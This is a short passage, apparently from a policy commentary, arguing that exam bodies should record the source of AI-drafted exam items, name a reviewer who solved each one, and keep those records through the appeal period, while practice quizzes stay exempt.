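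Imposing a duty on the exam body would fit the problem better than imposing one on the software, because the exam body knows which items count and for what. The duty could require the exam body to record the source of each item, name a reviewer who solved it, and keep both records for as long as a candidate can appeal. California's new rule on board approval for AI drafting is a small step in this direction. Practice quizzes could stay exempt, whichever program wrote them.
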